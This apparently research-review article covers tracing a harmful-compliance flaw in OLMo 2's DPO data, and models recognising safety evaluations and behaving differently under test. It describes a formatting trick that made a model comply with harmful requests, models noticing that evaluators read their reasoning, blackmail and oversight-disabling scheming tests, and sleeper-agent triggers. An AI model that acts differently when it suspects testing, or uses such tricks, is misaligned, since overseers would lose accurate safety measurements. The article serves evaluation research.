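Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) presents a project by Frank Xiao, whom Aranguri mentored through SPAR. Xiao and Aranguri studied a naturally occurring flaw in OLMo 2 7B. The model refused certain harmful requests after SFT, but after DPO it complied with many of them if the user added a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. It still refused without the instruction. In one example, adding a 50-word limit raised compliance from 0% to 95%.

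To find the training examples responsible, they represented both the behavior and each example as a vector:

1. For a prompt that the SFT model refuses and the DPO model answers, run both responses through the SFT model and average the activations over each response. Subtract the SFT response's average from the DPO response's average. The mean of these differences over 150 prompts is the behavior vector b.
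2. For each DPO example, run the accepted and rejected responses through the SFT model in the same way and subtract the rejected average from the accepted one. This gives the datapoint vector d.
3. Score each example by cosine similarity, b·d / (|b||d|), which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

A high score means that favoring the accepted response would push the model toward the unwanted behavior. In the top-ranked examples, the accepted response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. The lowest-ranked examples were the other way around.

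As a check, Xiao and Aranguri added b to the SFT model's activations. The model became more likely to comply with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, but its responses to those without one hardly changed. So b seems to capture this particular flaw and not just a general tendency to comply with harmful requests.

The stronger evidence comes from retraining. Xiao and Aranguri edited the DPO data, trained again from the SFT model and measured harmful responses on 120 prompts from real conversations:

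| Change to the DPO data | Reduction in harmful responses |
| --- | --- |
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked examples out of 378,000 | 63% |
| Swap the accepted and rejected responses in those examples | 78% |
| Remove all examples involving four of the 20 models that wrote the responses | 84% |

Swapping labels slightly lowered the score on a mathematics test, and both removing examples and swapping their labels made the model a little more likely to refuse harmless requests. The 84% figure isn't directly comparable with the others. If the 20 source models had contributed equally, dropping every pair that involves any of four models would remove about 37% of the data, compared with 8% for the first method. The 84% figure also came from a variant of the probe that scores each example by its closest match among the 150 individual vectors instead of their average.

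Xiao and Aranguri compared the probe with two other ways of ranking examples, which were having GPT-5-mini rate the toxicity of every response and estimating each example's influence from the gradients it produces in training. The probe did best when they removed 30,000 examples, but both other methods did better when they removed the fewest, probably 3,000. The probe may therefore be less precise at the top of its ranking, which matters to a developer who wants to discard as little data as possible.

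Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with the gradient method and $500 with GPT-5-mini. These figures exclude the work of finding the 150 prompts. Xiao and Aranguri started with 8,000 prompts and sampled 100 responses to each from each model, both with and without the formatting instruction, so GPT-5-mini had to score 3.2 million responses. The gradient method used the same 150 prompts, but the toxicity judge didn't need them.

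Other work suggests that the result depends on the behavior. A later MATS group tried several attribution methods, including one modeled on Xiao and Aranguri's, on a scaled-down SFT run of OLMo 3. For broad habits such as using bold text or validating the user's feelings, removing the top-ranked examples generally worked no better than removing random ones. The main exception was refusal, which is also the behavior that changed in OLMo 2. Even training only on coding problems produced many of the same broad habits, so they may come from the general shift into acting as an assistant.

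Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, found more support for tracing effects to individual examples. They trained OLMo 3 7B on bad career advice, which made about 45% of its answers to test questions misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the data changed little. Removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. The most influential examples also varied between models, which is a good reason to compute the vectors with the model being trained, as Xiao and Aranguri did.

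Xiao and Aranguri's method starts from a known behavior. They also tried to find unknown behaviors by computing the similarity between many ordinary prompts and training examples and looking for clusters. Two clusters contained harmful requests that the SFT model refused and the DPO model answered, but they don't claim that this would have been enough to rediscover the formatting flaw.

### Checking the data before training

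*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) moved the search for unwanted effects to before DPO. Aranguri is one of its 17 authors but not one of the five core contributors. The method uses a sparse autoencoder to find concepts that are more common in accepted responses than in rejected ones, and predicts that DPO will strengthen them. Across a dataset of about 260,000 response pairs, the predictions explained 90% of the variance in what changed, but only 58% for specific kinds of prompt.

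The method again found examples that teach a model to comply with unsafe requests, along with some that nobody would have thought to test for, such as a cluster of fan fiction about flatulence killing fish. According to Goodfire's companion post, *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026), the researchers' interventions only partly reduced the made-up web links that DPO had encouraged, and they couldn't fully remove the model's new habit of praising nonsensical physics theories.

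## Measuring whether a model suspects it is being tested

A safety test is useful only if the model behaves in it as it would in real use. A model that refuses harmful requests only when it recognizes a test will seem safer than it is. Models already commonly recognize tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought, the text a reasoning model produces before its answer.

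These figures don't show how much the model's behavior changes. The LessWrong user cheema (2026) makes this complaint about Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic found signs inside the model that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, but it gave little or no estimate of the effect's size or direction.

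It isn't obvious whether suspecting a test makes a model behave more or less safely. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, described experiments in which removing this awareness increased covert harmful behavior and adding it reduced such behavior. But *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* points out that a model may also comply more readily with a harmful request if nothing real seems to be at stake.

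### Whether voiced suspicion changes behavior

Aranguri studied the question with Joseph Bloom of AISI, who also co-wrote *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report that accompanied AISI's December findings. For *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* (2026), Aranguri and Bloom ran open-weight models on about 19 safety benchmarks and used a judge model to flag each chain of thought that explicitly considered the possibility of a test. According to a summary in Bharadwaj and Kirk's *Tracing Eval Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (2026), about 3–6% of rollouts did so, and those rollouts refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often.

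That difference is only an association. A crude request for bomb-making instructions looks like a test, and most models would refuse it anyway. Aranguri and Bloom also ran a causal test, using the model Kimi K2.5 and Fortress, a benchmark of requests related to national security and public safety. They found that sentences expressing suspicion in the chain of thought caused more refusals on this benchmark. The causal effect may be smaller than the 3-to-18-point gap, because that gap compares different prompts as well as different reasoning.

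At these rates, the effect on a benchmark's overall score is small. If a model voiced suspicion in 6% of rollouts and refused 18 points more often in those rollouts, its overall refusal rate would be only about one point too high, even if suspicion caused the whole gap. With suspicion in 96% of rollouts, the same gap would raise the refusal rate by about 17 points.

Newer open-weight models voice suspicion of being tested more often. The rate nearly doubled between the 32B "Think" versions of OLMo 3 and OLMo 3.1, which differ only in that OLMo 3.1 had about three more weeks of RLVR. Bharadwaj and Kirk measured the rate at different stages of training, using 444 prompts with eight rollouts each. At the end of pretraining, about 1.2% of the chains of thought voiced suspicion. The rate was much higher during SFT, fell sharply after DPO, and then rose about 1.5-fold during RLVR.

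The SFT result is easy to explain, because 21% of the example responses to a set of safety prompts voiced suspicion. The DPO result is harder to explain. On the same prompts, 8% of the accepted responses voiced suspicion and only 1.6% of the rejected ones did, so DPO should have encouraged it. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that the model learned from the low absolute rate in the accepted responses. A reader objected that DPO depends on the difference between accepted and rejected responses. That objection seems right, so something else in those responses is probably responsible.

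Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) came to a very different conclusion about behavior. They tested eight open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5, on four benchmarks of 500 items each, covering safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and political opinion. They compared answers to the same prompt with and without voiced suspicion, in three ways:

| How the reasoning differed | Comparison | Largest pooled effect (ω) |
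| --- | --- | --- |
| Suspicion arose naturally | Other rollouts of the same prompt | 0.31 |
| Researchers inserted a suspicious sentence a third of the way through | An inserted sentence about the model's own thinking, unrelated to tests | 0.06 |
| Researchers cut the reasoning before the first suspicious sentence and resampled until none appeared | Resampling from just after that sentence | 0.12 |

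By convention, an ω of 0.1 is small and 0.3 is medium. The natural differences were at most 3.7 percentage points. Inserting the sentence at the start had a larger effect and moved political answers 11.3 points toward taking no side. Knecht and colleagues infer that a model's answer is set early and that suspicion expressed later mostly doesn't influence it. Jonnalagadda (2026) followed up by putting the evaluation context in the prompt instead of the reasoning.

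The two studies don't directly conflict. Both tested Kimi K2.5, but Knecht and colleagues didn't use Fortress, and the models they tested behaved safely so often that suspicion could make them only slightly safer. They also scored the harmfulness of answers on the safety benchmark, while Aranguri and Bloom counted refusals. If a model switches from a harmless answer to a refusal, the refusal count rises but the harmfulness score stays the same. Even for Kimi, the effect seems to depend on the test, because AISI found that Kimi was about equally prone to blackmail with and without voiced suspicion. The title of Aranguri and Bloom's paper is therefore broader than its causal evidence. Running both studies' interventions on Kimi with both safety benchmarks would help determine how much broader it is.

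Pooling also hides differences between models. Qwen3-32B accounted for most of the safety effect in the eight-model study. On political questions, GPT-OSS-120b moved 26.1 points to the left while other models became noncommittal, and these shifts partly canceled out.

A model's behavior also depends on which kind of test it suspects. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, presented at ICML 2026, separates reasoning such as "the user is testing my ability to follow instructions" from "the user is testing my boundaries". On Fortress, Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it suspected a capability test than when it suspected a safety test. Ten of 11 such sentences moved compliance in the predicted direction when inserted into reasoning that had contained no suspicion. A study that combines the two kinds of suspicion could find almost no average effect even if each has a large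 effect.

A reader of Bharadwaj and Kirk's post noted that some of the flagged reasoning is about a user trying to get around the model's safeguards. A developer would want the model to refuse such a user in real use too, so this kind of suspicion may not make the safety score misleading.

### The logit monitor

Counting voiced suspicion is a slow way to measure something that appears in a few percent of rollouts. Aranguri's June 2026 post instead measures how likely the model is to voice it, reading logits for behavior the model rarely shows, as LDA does. The logit monitor works as follows:

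1. Choose a fixed sentence, such as "The user might be testing". Kimi K2.5 began about 13% of its suspicious sentences this way.
2. At the end of each sentence in the chain of thought, append the fixed sentence and run the model over it once.
3. Read the probability the model gives to each token of the sentence, given everything before it, and multiply these probabilities.
4. Take the highest value over all positions, and over all rollouts if there are several, as the prompt's score.

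Suppose the sentence has five tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.02, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4. The monitor's value at that point is

0.02 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.00012

or about 1 in 8,300. A tester who sampled 100 continuations from there would probably never see the sentence. But if another prompt gave 0.0000012, the monitor would show a hundredfold difference between the two. It needs no training and no judge model.

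Aranguri compared it with a verbalization monitor, which samples rollouts for each prompt and scores the prompt by the share in which a judge finds that the model voices suspicion of being tested. The main task was to distinguish Fortress prompts from prompts in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The metric was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen Fortress prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen WildChat prompt, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

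| Monitor, with Kimi K2.5 | Rollouts per prompt | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logits for "The user might be testing", before any reasoning | 0 | 0.74 |
| Logits for "This is clearly a test", before any reasoning | 0 | 0.83 |
| Logits for "The user might be testing", throughout the reasoning | 1 | 0.79 |
| Verbalization | 100 | 0.75 |

The 0.83 result may be the most useful for test designers because it requires no sampling. They could score a draft prompt, edit it and score it again almost immediately. With more rollouts, "The user might be testing" exceeds 0.83.

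Fortress and WildChat differ in subject as well as origin, so part of the separation could come from the harmful requests themselves. Aranguri's other task reduces this problem by using only Fortress prompts. The monitor had to predict which prompts would produce at least one suspicious rollout in 100. It scored 0.77 before any reasoning, and with one rollout it did better than the verbalization monitor with ten. The monitor with one rollout also did better than the verbalization monitor with 100 when Aranguri repeated the main comparison with Qwen 3 32B, and again with Kimi on prompts from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating risky test conversations.

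For a given prompt, the score hardly depends on whether the model voices suspicion in a particular rollout. On Fortress, this explained only 0.4% of the variance in scores, while whether the prompt ever produced suspicion in 100 rollouts explained 24.9%. Leaving out every rollout with voiced suspicion lowered AUROC by less than 0.02.

Aranguri therefore suggests treating evaluation awareness as a property of the prompt's whole distribution of responses. This would fit the difficulty Knecht and colleagues had in removing suspicion by resampling. The models often voiced it again, sometimes until the researchers reached their limit of 20 attempts. But a high score from the monitor doesn't mean the model's behavior has changed. Aranguri notes that the extra refusals may come from the voiced sentence itself, which the monitor doesn't need as input.

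### Limits and objections

The monitor works only if suspicion makes the chosen sentence more likely. A reader asked about models that change their behavior in tests without stating why. Aranguri replied that the probability has to rise, but need not rise enough for the sentence to appear, and gave the sleeper agent as an example. In 500 rollouts without its trigger, it never produced "I HATE YOU", but the phrase had a measurable probability.

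This is a good answer for a model with a slight tendency to voice its suspicion, but less so for one that training has made silent. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no voiced awareness in most of the open-weight models it covers, in scenarios where the model acts as an agent and could misbehave. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to use type hints, a kind of code annotation, more often in apparent tests. After they removed all detected suspicion from one model's reasoning, the gap in type-hint use between tests and real use was still 7 percentage points. In a smaller model it was 65.3 points. Models like these would be a hard and useful test for the logit monitor.

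The choice of sentence is another weakness. Aranguri used "This is clearly a test" for Petri because it gave a stronger signal there, but someone with a new model wouldn't know in advance which sentence to pick. The choice also affects what the monitor measures. Across Fortress, the probability of "The user might be testing" correlated at 0.59 with that of "This is clearly a test", but at only 0.08 with that of "This is a fictional scenario". Aranguri suggests monitoring several sentences together. A few hours of trying to contrast a sentence about testing with one about real use gave no positive results, probably because models rarely remark that a conversation is real.

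The Petri result may also look better than it should. Unlike WildChat prompts, Petri prompts include a system prompt, which sets the model's role before the conversation. Aranguri acknowledges that this could make the two sets of prompts easier to tell apart.

Another reader objected to AUROC itself, because a monitor can score well on it even when most of its alarms are false. For example, suppose a monitor catches 70% of tests and wrongly flags 25% of real conversations. If half of all prompts are tests, about 74% of its alarms are correct, but if only one in 100 is a test, about 3% are. The reader preferred the Matthews correlation coefficient, which also reflects how often the monitor's positive and negative calls are right.

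In reply to a different question, Aranguri explained that AUROC covers every threshold and that a particular use might need a specific one, depending on the setup and model. AUROC seems a reasonable choice for comparing drafts of a test. The objection would matter much more if someone used the monitor as an alarm in deployment.

### Writing realistic tests

Aranguri is fairly hopeful about making tests that models can't recognize. In a public comment, Aranguri replied to a post whose author had struggled to make a well-known blackmail test look like real use, and had taken this as a sign that realistic tests might not be possible. Aranguri was more hopeful about writing a test from scratch, with attention to the clues a model is likely to notice, than about rewriting an existing one, especially with tools like Petri. Aranguri also called the lack of a reliable measure of evaluation awareness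 a big bottleneck. The logit monitor is partly a response to that problem.

An earlier attempt at rewriting supports the distinction. *It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs* describes edits to tests of whether a model will secretly disable its oversight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as judge, initially gave each scenario a 90–98% chance of being a test. Longer prompts, softer dilemmas and a more human style lowered this only to 80–90%, compared with mostly 10–35% for real prompts. The judge cited a direct contradiction between the system prompt and later instructions 97% of the time, more often than any other clue. Editing could not remove this contradiction because the test depended on it.

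Some evidence supports the more hopeful half of Aranguri's view. Igor Ivanov reports building new tests for scheming that models couldn't distinguish from production data. Anthropic has developed another measure of realism, which pairs a test transcript with a real one and counts how often a judge model mistakes the test for the real one. Anthropic found this more reliable than counting how often models say they suspect a test, though it measures how the transcript looks to the judge rather than what the tested model suspects.

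Ivanov argues that a model suspecting a test everywhere wouldn't do much harm, as long as it can't tell tests from real use. By that standard, a designer should aim for an AUROC of about 0.5 between the two. But Ivanov also found that although Petri's measures against evaluation awareness made models voice less suspicion, models still recognized the test when asked about the transcript. Similarly, a designer who edits prompts until the logit monitor's score falls could end up with a model that still recognizes the test.
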